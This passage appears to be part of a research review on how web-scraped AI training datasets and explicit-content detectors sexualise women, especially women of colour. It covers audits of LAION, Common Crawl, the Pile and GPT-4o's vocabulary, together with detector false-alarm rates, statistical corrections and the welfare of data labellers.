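Birhane and colleagues attribute the problem to alt text written for search engines. They assert that most images with alt text that scraping tools can download are pornographic, but they give no figures. This is hard to reconcile with Schuhmann's sample, in which 12 of 3,456 images were explicit, even allowing for the earlier filtering. A weaker claim, that pornographers name ethnicity more often than other publishers do, would fit both the high rate for "Latina" and the low rate for the whole dataset.

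Despite all this, the counts are evidence that explicit material often accompanies "Latina" in LAION-400M, and probably "Desi" as well.

### How LAION and Google responded

Schuhmann and colleagues published their paper on LAION-400M about a month after the audit. It does not mention the audit.

LAION responded in its 2022 paper on LAION-5B. In it, Schuhmann and colleagues credit Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe with opening the discussion of the limits of weakly curated data, and say that these findings motivated them to improve the tagging of inappropriate content. Their new explicit-content detector flagged 3% of LAION-5B, compared with under 1% of LAION-400M. Because the detector had changed, the higher figure does not show that pornography increased.

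The paper also says that LAION agrees with the auditors, authorises the dataset for academic purposes only and strongly advises against using it in products. The auditors had gone further and asked for a licence that would confine LAION-400M to research. They had not asked LAION to withdraw it, since withdrawn datasets tend to stay in circulation and outsiders need something to examine. LAION released the LAION-5B metadata under the same Creative Commons licence as before. Because that licence allows commercial use, the restriction was only advice, and Stable Diffusion's developers used the data despite it.

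Google's researchers considered the audit when deciding what to do with their image generators. The developers of Imagen cited it among their reasons for judging the model unsuitable for public use. The developers of Parti reported that adding LAION-400M at the fine-tuning stage improved the model but also led it to produce explicit images in some contexts. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the relevant passages.

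### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

*Into the LAION's Den* mainly examines whether a larger dataset also contains a higher proportion of hateful text. Some developers had argued that quantity makes up for poor captions because the errors average out. Birhane and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the much larger English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

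They ran the captions through *pysentimiento*, an open-source toolkit with a classifier for misogyny and racism. The classifier scores each caption between 0 and 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5, and the "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions that failed.

| Dataset | Hate content rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% |
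| LAION-2B-en | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise as nearly 12%. This figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second ((0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%). The central estimates rise by 15%, from 298 to 344 failed captions in every 100,000.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Birhane and colleagues also calculated the rate for each of the 160 files separately, and although the two ranges overlap, a statistical test found a significant difference between the averages. It is less clear that size was the cause. LAION had lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which could have let in captions that matched their images less well. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, alongside their own hypothesis that the scraping had reached lower-quality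 parts of Common Crawl. Since LAION-2B-en lists the CLIP score of every pair, one could test the effect of the cut-off by excluding pairs below 0.3 and recalculating the rate.

LAION's new detector gives each image in LAION-2B-en a score for explicit content from 0 to 1. About 6.3% of images that scored at least 0.5 had captions that were probably hateful, some 26 times the rate among the rest (0.24%). However, the overall correlation between the image scores and the captions' hate scores was weak (0.23), and the auditors found captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures, which an image-only filter would let through.

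None of this measures the sexualisation of women by race. The auditors did not sort the captions by the group they mention, so the rise could come entirely from captions about men, or about no one in particular. The category is also broad. Their examples include a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, which scored 0.90 for hatefulness but isn't sexual, and a caption that reads like the title of a sadomasochistic video, which scored 0.97 but mentions no woman of colour. A classifier built to find hostility may well also give a low score to a caption that sexualises a woman in admiring language, with an ethnic label and a compliment on her body.

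Birhane and colleagues published their scores, so a later study could select the captions that name a group and calculate a rate for each group. That study would first have to check the classifier, *pysentimiento*, for errors that vary by group. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how it performs on different varieties of English, and they cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on hate-speech data marked tweets in African-American English as abusive substantially more often than other tweets.

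## Sexual content in text corpora

Researchers have measured explicit text in several corpora (large collections of text), but they have seldom recorded whom it describes. Image captions are usually short, and each belongs to one picture. Language models, however, train on whole web pages, books and articles, in which the name of a group and a sexual word can appear a thousand words apart and be unrelated. An auditor therefore has to decide how close the two must be to count as linked, and also whether an article about rape counts as sexual content.

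### A word list for Common Crawl

For *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November/December 2020 release. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, about 115 gigabytes of text. They compiled a list of words and phrases from pornographic websites and counted how many appeared on each page.

| Listed sexual terms on the page | Whole sample | "High-quality" third | "Low-quality" third |
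|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

The estimate for the whole sample falls from about 138,000 pages at the loosest threshold to about 43,000 at the strictest. A single listed word may come from a news report or a page about health. Ten listed words are much better evidence of pornography, but a pornographic video page with little text may not contain that many. Luccioni and Viviano could find no trained classifier of explicit text to compare with their list, so the list's error rate is unknown.

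For hate speech, three detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages, but not the same pages. A comparison between groups depends on which pages are flagged, so two methods with similar totals could still give different results.

### Sorting pages by perplexity

The "quality" in the table's headings is a measure of how much a page reads like Wikipedia. Dataset builders often use it to decide which pages to keep. They train a language model on Wikipedia and have it predict each page word by word. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* words a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the page's perplexity is

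$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

If a model assigns the two words of a text probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, the text has a perplexity of √10,000, or 100. It would be the same if each word had been one of 100 equally likely options. Perplexity is low for encyclopaedic prose and high for a page of stacked-up search keywords.

Luccioni and Viviano ranked their pages by perplexity and divided them into thirds. Pages with ten or more sexual terms were 25 times as common in the third least like Wikipedia as in the third most like it. At the loosest threshold, the ratio was only about two. If the thirds are equal in size, the middle one must have had a rate of 1.30% at that threshold, lower than the 1.81% in the "high-quality" third. The most likely reason is that pages on anatomy, medicine or law use a listed word or two. If so, the overall 2.36% includes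 many pages that aren't pornographic.

Perplexity is still a crude way to remove pornography. Even in the worst third, 98% of pages had fewer than ten listed terms, so a builder who dropped that third would lose about 50 pages for each one with ten or more. Gao and colleagues suspect that a similar perplexity filter made another corpus, CC-100, too narrow. A model they trained on CC-100 predicted the varied text of the Pile less well than one trained on raw Common Crawl.

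This loss could matter for women of colour if ordinary writing about them reads less like Wikipedia than ordinary writing about white women does. In an invented example, each group has 200 explicit pages and 800 ordinary ones, so both have an explicit rate of 20%. A filter removes 90% of the explicit pages for both groups, along with 60% of the ordinary pages about women of colour and 20% of those about white women. The explicit rate falls to 5.9% for women of colour and 3.0% for white women, so two equal rates now differ by a factor of nearly 2. Luccioni and Viviano did not sort their thirds by the groups that the pages mention.

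They warn that pornographic websites often depict sexual violence against women, especially women of colour, and that models might reproduce it. They cite three earlier studies of pornography, including one about how it depicts Black women and men. Their own closest observation is that many pages flagged by one of the hate-speech detectors were pornographic and mentioned violence towards particular ethnic groups, but they do not count these pages or name the groups.

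### Word associations in the Pile

Gao and colleagues came nearer to a comparison when they documented the Pile. They looked at which words occur in the same sentence as "he" and "she", and scored each word *w* by the difference between the two rates, weighted by the square root of its frequency *f*:

$$\text{score}(w)=\bigl(r_{\text{she}}(w)-r_{\text{he}}(w)\bigr)\sqrt{f(w)}$$

The weighting keeps rare words from dominating. For the same score, a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only a tenth of the difference that a word occurring 100 times does. The adjectives and adverbs most associated with "she" include "sexual", "hot" and "lesbian", as well as "little", "married" and "happy". The list for "she" also includes "black", which may describe dresses and hair as often as people. The list for "he" has no sexual words and includes "military", "political" and "criminal".

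That ambiguity is why the team changed its method for race. "Black" and "white" often have nothing to do with race, so the researchers searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" instead. The words most associated with each group were:

- **Black:** "unarmed", "civil", "scary" and "criminal", among others
- **Asian:** mostly places and nationalities, with "dietary" and "secondary"
- **Hispanic:** "Mexican", "medical", "educational" and "cervical"
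- **White:** "rich", "superior", "good" and "stupid"

None of the words listed for any of the four groups is sexual, but this is weak evidence about whether text corpora sexualise women of colour. The table combines men and women, so reports about unarmed Black men can displace words typical of sentences about Black women. The lists leave out nouns, which make up much of pornography's vocabulary. The phrases may also miss relevant text, because "Latina" already means a woman, so writers seldom add "woman", and pornography sites often write "girl" where a newspaper would write "woman". PubMed Central's medical articles also make up 14% of the Pile by weight, against 18% for Common Crawl, and "cervical" beside "Hispanic" probably comes from cancer research.

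The researchers also averaged the sentiment of the surrounding words, on a scale where negative numbers mean negative language. Black had the lowest average (−0.15), followed by white (−0.11), Asian (−0.03) and Hispanic (−0.02). The researchers suggest that all four averages are negative because newspapers use phrases like "an Asian man" to describe suspects. Sentiment is a poor guide to sexualisation, since sexualised language such as a leering compliment can score as positive.

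The team abandoned an analysis that might have been more informative. They had planned to sort a list of offensive words into sexual terms, slurs, words that were both, and words that were neither, and to measure each category in every part of the Pile. They gave up because people misspell such words on purpose and because the same word belongs in different categories depending on context.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a newer and much larger corpus, with 15 trillion tokens of text from 96 Common Crawl releases. Its bias analysis covers gender, religion and age, but not race. The associations were generally not strong. The most skewed ones linked religion to intimacy, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles", which resemble the dating advertisements that Urman and Makhortykh found on Google. A separate analysis, which also omits race, covers FineWeb-Edu, a subset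 of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier selected for educational value. There, the link to intimacy was weaker, and "woman" was associated with "pregnancy" instead.

### Pornography in multilingual corpora

Some auditors have compared languages instead of groups of people. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five multilingual datasets, usually 100 lines per language. They mainly judged whether the text was in the right language and whether any translations were correct, but they also flagged pornography.

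| Dataset | Pornographic share, all languages equal | Weighted by size of language |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| ParaCrawl | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| OSCAR | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| mC4 | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| WikiMatrix | 0.00% | 0.00% |

CCAligned, a collection of matching sentences in English and other languages, stands out because more than 10% of the sample was pornographic in 11 of the 65 languages that the volunteers checked. The samples are small, so finding 10 pornographic lines in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 18%. But chance is unlikely to explain results above 10% in 11 languages.

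Whether smaller or larger languages contain more pornography depends on the dataset, so these figures do not show that it is generally concentrated in the languages of poorer countries. In CCAligned, smaller languages had more, since the average falls when large languages count for more. The same weighting more than triples the average in OSCAR, where larger languages had more. mC4 has little by either average, at least partly because its builders dropped pages that contained words from a blocklist.

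Another possible explanation is how CCAligned's builders collected pages. They looked for pages whose addresses were identical except for a language code. A pornography site that publishes machine translations of its pages in dozens of languages would fit that pattern. In a language with few other translated websites, a handful of such sites could supply much of the collection. This is a guess, because Kreutzer and colleagues did not trace the pornographic lines to their sources.

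The language of a text is also a weak proxy for whether it describes women of colour. A pornographic sentence in Swahili may describe a white woman, a man or nobody in particular, and Spanish and English each have many white and non-white speakers. Language labels are also often wrong. Only 2% of the sentences that CCAligned labels as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, were usable Oromo, so pornography in that collection is almost no evidence of how people write about Oromo women.

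A translation system trained on CCAligned may learn pornographic phrases as a large part of its vocabulary in a small language. That would harm the language's speakers regardless of whom the phrases describe.

### Traces in a model's vocabulary

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, but anyone can download the vocabulary of GPT-4o. A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short phrases. Developers usually choose the tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase can only become a token if it occurs very often in that text.

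*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the roughly 1,660 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that are more than two Chinese characters long. A panel of six experts classed 219 of them (13.2%) as adult content and 459 (27.7%) as online gambling. Some phrases look innocent, and the experts had to look up what they referred to. GPT-5 has the same vocabulary. GPT-4's older vocabulary has no such tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's has six in the adult category. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) also reports gambling and adult terms among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens.

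One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary is the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic performer. Zhang and colleagues used the token's number, 185,946, to estimate how much related material the training data contained. Frequent tokens tend to enter the vocabulary early and get low numbers, and the researchers measured this relationship in open datasets. They estimated that the name occurred about 2.6 times as often as a common polite greeting, and that web pages related to her made up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

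The researchers rightly call the second figure speculation. When they tested the method on the Chinese part of mC4, where they could check the answer, it estimated the total share of polluted content at 3.1%, compared with a true value of 2.1%. They also mixed pages about the performer into the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary, in which her name landed at position 181,497, a close match. But the Pile is 97% English, so the experiment doesn't directly test a share of Chinese text. Related pages also aren't necessarily pornographic. In mC4 the researchers found an ordinary news page with gambling spam at the top and bottom that repeated one phrase 67 times.

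It is also unclear whether GPT-4o trained on much of this text. When asked to explain the polluted tokens, it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 88% for normal Chinese tokens, and it often failed even to repeat the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases were common in the first stage of training and missing from later stages. *Problematic Tokens* raises the possibility that such tokens were rare or absent throughout training, which would happen if OpenAI had built the vocabulary from unfiltered text and then cleaned the data before training the model. In that case, the tokens would be evidence of what a crawler collects, not of what GPT-4o learned.

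The only evidence about women of colour in the vocabulary is one Japanese woman's name. The experts sorted the tokens by subject and did not record whom the phrases describe. Chinese pornography presumably often features East Asian women, just as much English-language pornography features white women, so its presence alone does not imply a disproportion. A comparison would require an equivalent list for English, but the panel did not examine English tokens.

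### Sexual violence in generated text

A model trained on a corpus that links a group to sexual content may reproduce that link in its own text. In *Algorithmic bias: sexualized violence against women in GPT-3 models*, Wyer and Black (2025) gave three OpenAI models sentence openings adapted from Noble's work on search engines, such as "Women can", "Women should not" and "Why are women so", and used the same openings for "men" and "people". Between February 2021 and April 2022, they collected 90,000 completions of up to 100 tokens each.

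BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, sorted the completions by grouping texts with similar embeddings and describing each group by its most characteristic words. Sexualised violence was the largest topic for women, followed by abortion. Together they made up 24% of the text in the 15 largest topics, and other sexual content made up a further 8%. For men, God and superheroes accounted for 56%. The men's topics included sexual ones, such as Viagra, but not sexualised violence, and the topics for "people" did not mention violence. According to a separate classifier, toxic text about women increased from the first model to the last, while toxic text about men decreased.

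The gap between women and men is large, and the comparison is fair because the openings are identical. It is less clear how much of the text presents women as sexual objects. The example Wyer and Black discuss belittles rape victims, but a topic about rape could also contain passages that condemn rape. The opening "Why are women so" makes a complaint a likely continuation. The models are more than four years old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

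None of the prompts mentioned race. One topic in the combined text concerned Muslims and prominently featured the word "hijab", which shows that a model can bring up Muslim women unprompted. Wyer and Black do not describe that topic as sexual. To test whether a model sexualises women of colour more than white women, one could repeat the experiment with openings such as "Latina women can", "Black women can" and "white women can", and the equivalents for men.

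### The missing comparison

None of these audits compares how often explicit text accompanies words for women of colour and words for white women. Luccioni and Viviano measured explicit text but did not break it down by group, and Gao and colleagues measured gender and race separately. Dodge and colleagues made this kind of comparison between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4, but they measured sentiment.

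A suitable count would start with "Black woman", "Asian woman" and "white woman", along with their plurals and the same terms with "girl". Writers often leave whiteness unstated, so a search for "white woman" will return many passages that are about race. The count should therefore also include pairs that don't depend on naming whiteness, such as "Colombian woman" and "Polish woman", although nationality is an imperfect stand-in because many Colombian women are white. "Latina" needs separate treatment because no single everyday word means a white woman. Matching terms for men would show whether a difference is specific to women.

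The next step is to draw random passages of perhaps 100 words around each term and label them. Pornography should have its own category, separate from news about sexual violence, health information and other non-pornographic text about sex. Otherwise an article about the rape of Indigenous women would count as evidence that the corpus sexualises them. The group's name should be hidden from both human labellers and classifiers, because a classifier that has learned to associate "Latina" with pornography would label too many passages containing that word as pornographic.

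The number of passages is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[r_A(1-r_A)+r_B(1-r_B)\bigr]}{(r_A-r_B)^2}$$

passages per term. If the true rates were 4% and 2%, that would be about 1,140, which a small team could read by hand. The formula assumes that the passages are independent, and thousands of pages from one pornography site are not, so the sample should include at most one passage per website. That gives a rate per site. A model trains on all the pages, however, so a second sample without this limit would be needed to estimate how often the model encounters the association. FineWeb and the Common Crawl archive are both public, and running the count on each would give the rates before and after filtering.

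## Detectors of explicit images and their errors

LAION-5B contains billions of images, too many for people to review, so the 3% explicit share that LAION reported comes from an explicit-content detector. If such a detector makes more mistakes with pictures of one group of women than with pictures of another, a comparison between the groups can show a false difference or miss a real one.

### From a picture to a flag

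In most of these detectors, a neural network, often CLIP's image network, turns the picture into an embedding. A much smaller program then turns the embedding into a score, or one score for each of several classes, and flags the picture if a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector with a scale from 0 to 1 gives the photograph of the nurse 0.05, a holiday picture from a beach 0.64 and a still from a pornographic video 0.98. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the still, while a threshold of 0.5 flags the beach picture too. Lowering the threshold catches more explicit pictures but causes more false alarms. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, the documentation for a detector in the company's data-curation software, advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold.

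Research on web datasets and image generators relies heavily on four detectors:

| Detector | What it reports | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M flag | "NSFW", "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY", depending on which category names lie closest to the image | None beyond CLIP's own |
| LAION's later detector | One score from 0 to 1 | About 242,000, from LAION's own data |
| Five-class model (NSFWJS) | Scores for "porn", "sexy", "hentai" (pornographic drawings), "drawings" and "neutral" | An unstated number, from a tool that scrapes explicit images |
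| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Whether the image lies too close to any concept on a fixed list | None beyond CLIP's own |

Even basic facts about these programs are hard to establish, such as how many concepts are on the safety checker's list. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, count 17 and describe them as undisclosed. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20 and give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples.

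LAION's later detector, which NVIDIA's software also uses, takes CLIP embeddings as input, and CLIP also helped to choose its training images. LAION's team searched LAION-400M for pictures whose embeddings were close to those of keywords for the same five classes, then added artworks and anime drawings. If CLIP places ordinary pictures of some women near the sexual keywords, those pictures may have entered the training set as examples of explicit content.

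The result also depends on which classes are counted. Leu and colleagues count a picture as explicit only if the five-class model gives "porn" a score above 0.7. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector with the same explicit classes but reports "sexy" and "hentai" as well as "porn". A photograph of a woman in a bikini could therefore raise the rate in the second study but not in the first.

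### False alarms for women and men

Leu and colleagues tested the last three detectors in the table on pictures from two research datasets. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains captioned images from the web, and MSCOCO contains captioned images with labelled objects. Annotators for earlier studies had labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people shown, and in GCC also their age. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label and treated them all as safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. For comparison, they ran the detectors on 11,685 pictures without people.

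On the pictures without people, LAION's detector raised one false alarm, the five-class model 10 and the safety checker 131. (The paper gives the five-class model's rate as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.09%. The rate and the average score seem to have changed places.) The detectors raised more false alarms on pictures of people, especially women:

| Detector | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
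|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's later detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Five-class model | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men. Most of the women it flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Many of the few men it flagged had a feminine or gender-nonconforming appearance. The safety checker showed a much smaller gap between women and men in GCC and practically none in MSCOCO, so the size of the gap depends on the detector.

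The researchers hid random regions of each picture and recorded how the score changed, to find which parts had raised it. LAION's detector responded mainly to faces. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face rather than to the man beside her, who was showing much more skin. A likely reason is that women's faces were more common in the explicit part of its training data than in the rest. The safety checker also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, which may account for some of its false alarms on pictures without people.

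Some of the 18.5% may not be mistakes by LAION's own standard, because LAION designed the detector to tag sexualised images as well as pornographic ones. By that standard, the detector may be right to flag a swimsuit picture that Leu and colleagues would count as a false alarm. They don't say how many of the flagged pictures were of this kind. Either way, a study that treats every flagged picture as pornography will overstate how much there is.

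### Skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues found fewer false alarms for darker skin with all three detectors and in both datasets, although someone who knows the history of sexualised images of Black women might expect more.

| Detector | GCC, lighter | GCC, darker | MSCOCO, lighter | MSCOCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's later detector | 8.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Five-class model | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
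| Safety checker | 5.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers advise caution because the datasets contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, which makes the rates for darker-skinned people less precise. The five-class model's rates are based on one flagged picture in GCC and three in MSCOCO. But a small sample doesn't bias a rate upward or downward. In GCC, LAION's detector flagged 20 of 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people and about 719 of 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people, a gap far too large to be chance.

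I would be more worried about who is in the pictures, if the pictures of darker-skinned people mostly show men.

The two datasets contain about twice as many pictures of men as of women. If skin tone made no difference to LAION's detector, and every picture showed only women or only men, women would have to make up about 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and only 7% of the darker-skinned ones to produce the gap in GCC. Such a large difference is unlikely, so gender probably explains only part of the gap. Age, clothing and setting could explain more of it.

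Leu and colleagues do not report results by gender and skin tone together, so they give no false-alarm rate for darker-skinned women. Skin tone is also a poor substitute for race, since labellers may well have put many East Asian and Latina women in the lighter group. If the pattern holds among women, a study that relies on these detectors will tend to understate how much explicit content shows darker-skinned women compared with lighter-skinned women.

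Flag rates also varied with age in GCC, the only one of the two datasets with age labels. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for ages 30 to 64, 1.2% for children under 15 and none of the 223 pictures of older people. The safety checker flagged children most often, at 9.1%. (The paper's text attributes these two patterns to the wrong detectors, but its table is clear.) Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. If a dataset's pictures of Latina women show younger people than its pictures of white women do, LAION's detector could flag more of them even if ethnicity itself had no effect on its results.

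### Missed images

Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit images the detectors miss, because they lacked a reliable set of labelled explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading and possessing such material.

Qu and colleagues did test detectors on sexual images, which they found by searching LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for unsafe keywords. They report the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

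$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of explicit images that the detector flags, FP is the number of non-explicit images it flags, and FN is the number of explicit images it misses. A perfect detector scores 1. On real images, the safety checker scored 0.83, LAION's detector scored 0.78, and NudeNet, another open-source detector, scored 0.65. All three did worse on generated images, partly because they missed nudity in an artistic style.

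A detector's F1 score isn't enough to correct the share of images it flags, because detectors with very different error rates can have the same score. On 100 explicit and 100 ordinary pictures, a detector that catches 90 of the explicit ones and wrongly flags 40 ordinary ones scores 0.78, and so does one that catches 70 and wrongly flags nine. Qu and colleagues also report their results by type of unsafe content rather than by the race or gender of the people shown.

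A more capable model would help, but running it on a large dataset would be expensive. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could answer questions about images, scored 0.87 on the real sexual images but cost about $20 per thousand images. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would have cost $117 million.

### Commercial detectors and newer checks

Detectors sold by large companies have similar problems with images of women. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of which also rate how "racy" (sexually suggestive) a picture is. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's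 tool labelled it "explicit nudity".

In the most informative test, one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, was the model. Microsoft's tool scored him below 22% for raciness when he was bare-chested, 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra was held beside him. Since the person stayed the same, the bra is the obvious explanation for the higher scores.

The Guardian chose its examples and gives no overall error rates, so its investigation shows that the tools can treat women and men very differently but not how often they do. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial results did not suggest that false alarms were disproportionately common for women. The article does not compare results by race. Such a comparison would matter for studies like *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) by the German broadcaster DW, which used Google's own detector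 to conclude that searches for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" and "Ukrainian women" return racier pictures than searches for "American women".

More recent work gives further reasons to check detectors by hand. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a manual review of a nudity detector found false alarms, and that the detector missed 11.94% of the items in a set of generated images with clear nudity. Doh and colleagues, whose detector flagged generated women more often than generated men, acknowledge that it may be biased. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged images of women generated from neutral prompts to be less explicit than the other images. These last two studies used different images, so their results don't contradict each other, but a gap that only a detector has found needs confirmation from people.

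### How errors create or hide a disparity

The formula for errors in the LAION-400M word list also applies to detectors. The share of a group's images that a detector flags is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that are actually explicit, *s* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that 5% of the images of each of two groups are explicit and that a detector catches 90% of them. If its false-alarm rate is 2% for one group and 6% for the other, it flags 6.4% of the first group's images and 10.2% of the second's. The second group's images are flagged 1.6 times as often, although both groups have the same share of explicit images. False alarms have so much influence because 95% of the images are not explicit. With the GCC false-alarm rates of LAION's detector, the same assumptions give flagged rates of 22.1% for women and 5.1% for men.

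Errors can also hide a real difference. In another invented example, 8% of the images of darker-skinned women and 4% of those of lighter-skinned women are explicit, and the detector again catches 90% of the explicit images. If the false-alarm rates are 2% and 6% respectively, in the direction that Leu and colleagues found for skin tone, the detector flags 9.0% of the images of darker-skinned women and 9.4% of those of lighter-skinned women, so the group with twice the share of explicit images appears to have a slightly smaller share.

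A detector can have different false-alarm rates for different groups even if it separates explicit from ordinary images about equally well in each. If one group's ordinary images tend to score higher, more of them will exceed a shared threshold. A similar pattern has been measured in models that look for disease in chest X-rays. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 117 such models. False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in all of them, but the ability to rank diseased above healthy X-rays differed significantly in only 40. One model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 34% of healthy X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients, although its ranking ability did not differ significantly by race.

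An auditor who knows the error rates can again recover the true share with the formula (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For the flagged rates of 6.4% and 10.2%, using each group's own false-alarm rate gives the true 5% for both. Using the average false-alarm rate of 4% for both groups gives 2.8% and 7.2%, which raises the relative rate from 1.6 to 2.6. A correction that ignores differences between groups can therefore be worse than no correction.

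### What the correction requires from people

Somebody therefore has to label many images from each group by hand. If an auditor estimates the 6% false-alarm rate from 500 ordinary images, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and the corrected explicit share could be from 2.6% to 7.3%. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to 4.2% to 5.7%. Both ranges assume that the detection rate is known exactly.

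Labelling random samples of flagged and unflagged images from the dataset itself is usually more efficient. For each group, the average of the two samples' explicit shares, weighted by how common flagged and unflagged images are in that group, estimates the true share without separate estimates of *s* and *f*. In the example with 6.4% and 10.2%, an auditor labelling 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images per group would look at 3,000 images, almost 600 of them explicit.

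A single labeller is not enough, because people disagree about which images are unsafe. Three of the *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or unusable, with two judging each image and the third stepping in when they disagreed. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Those labels covered violence, hate and other categories as well as sex, but the line between explicit and revealing pictures is also hard to draw. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told The Guardian that the people who labelled the training pictures for commercial detectors were probably straight men, who may see a man exercising as fit and a woman exercising as racy. If labellers judge the same clothing differently on a Black woman and a white woman, the correction will include their bias. A written definition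 and a varied group of labellers would reduce that risk.

Labelling explicit images can also harm the people who do it. Leu and colleagues cite research that links inspecting such images to damage to annotators' mental health, and Qu and colleagues did all their labelling themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. Anyone who opens random images from the original LAION-5B risks seeing child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to view or possess in many countries.

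Companies often outsource this kind of work. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on the outsourced staff who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators of material for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who want the companies to answer for the human toll. Three years later, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan workers were still doing underpaid training and moderation work and had formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists the absence of mental health protections among data workers' problems.

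Software can do some of the labelling. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a detector from the image company Freepik that sorts images into four levels of explicitness and was trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images. This spares people much of the exposure to explicit material, but someone still has to look at explicit images of each group to check how often the synthetic labels are wrong.

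## Labelling the people in a dataset by perceived race and gender

Even a perfect explicit-content detector would not determine whether the woman in a picture is Black, Asian or white. Auditors find that out from the caption, from the faces in the picture, or by labelling every person in it.

### Words, faces and whole people

The invented photograph of the nurse had the alt text "Latina nurse talking to a patient". A word count would record one use of "Latina" and nothing about the patient's race. Counting words takes little work, and nobody has to judge a stranger's race by her looks. But it finds only the people whose race the publisher chose to mention, and pornographers may mention race more often than other publishers do.

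A face classifier instead finds each face in the picture and assigns it a perceived race and gender. It is usually trained on close-up portraits that people have labelled. It fails when the face is turned away, too small or outside the frame, which may well be common in pornography. An earlier project found faces in about 50 million LAION-400M images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for whole bodies and detected people in more than twice as many images.

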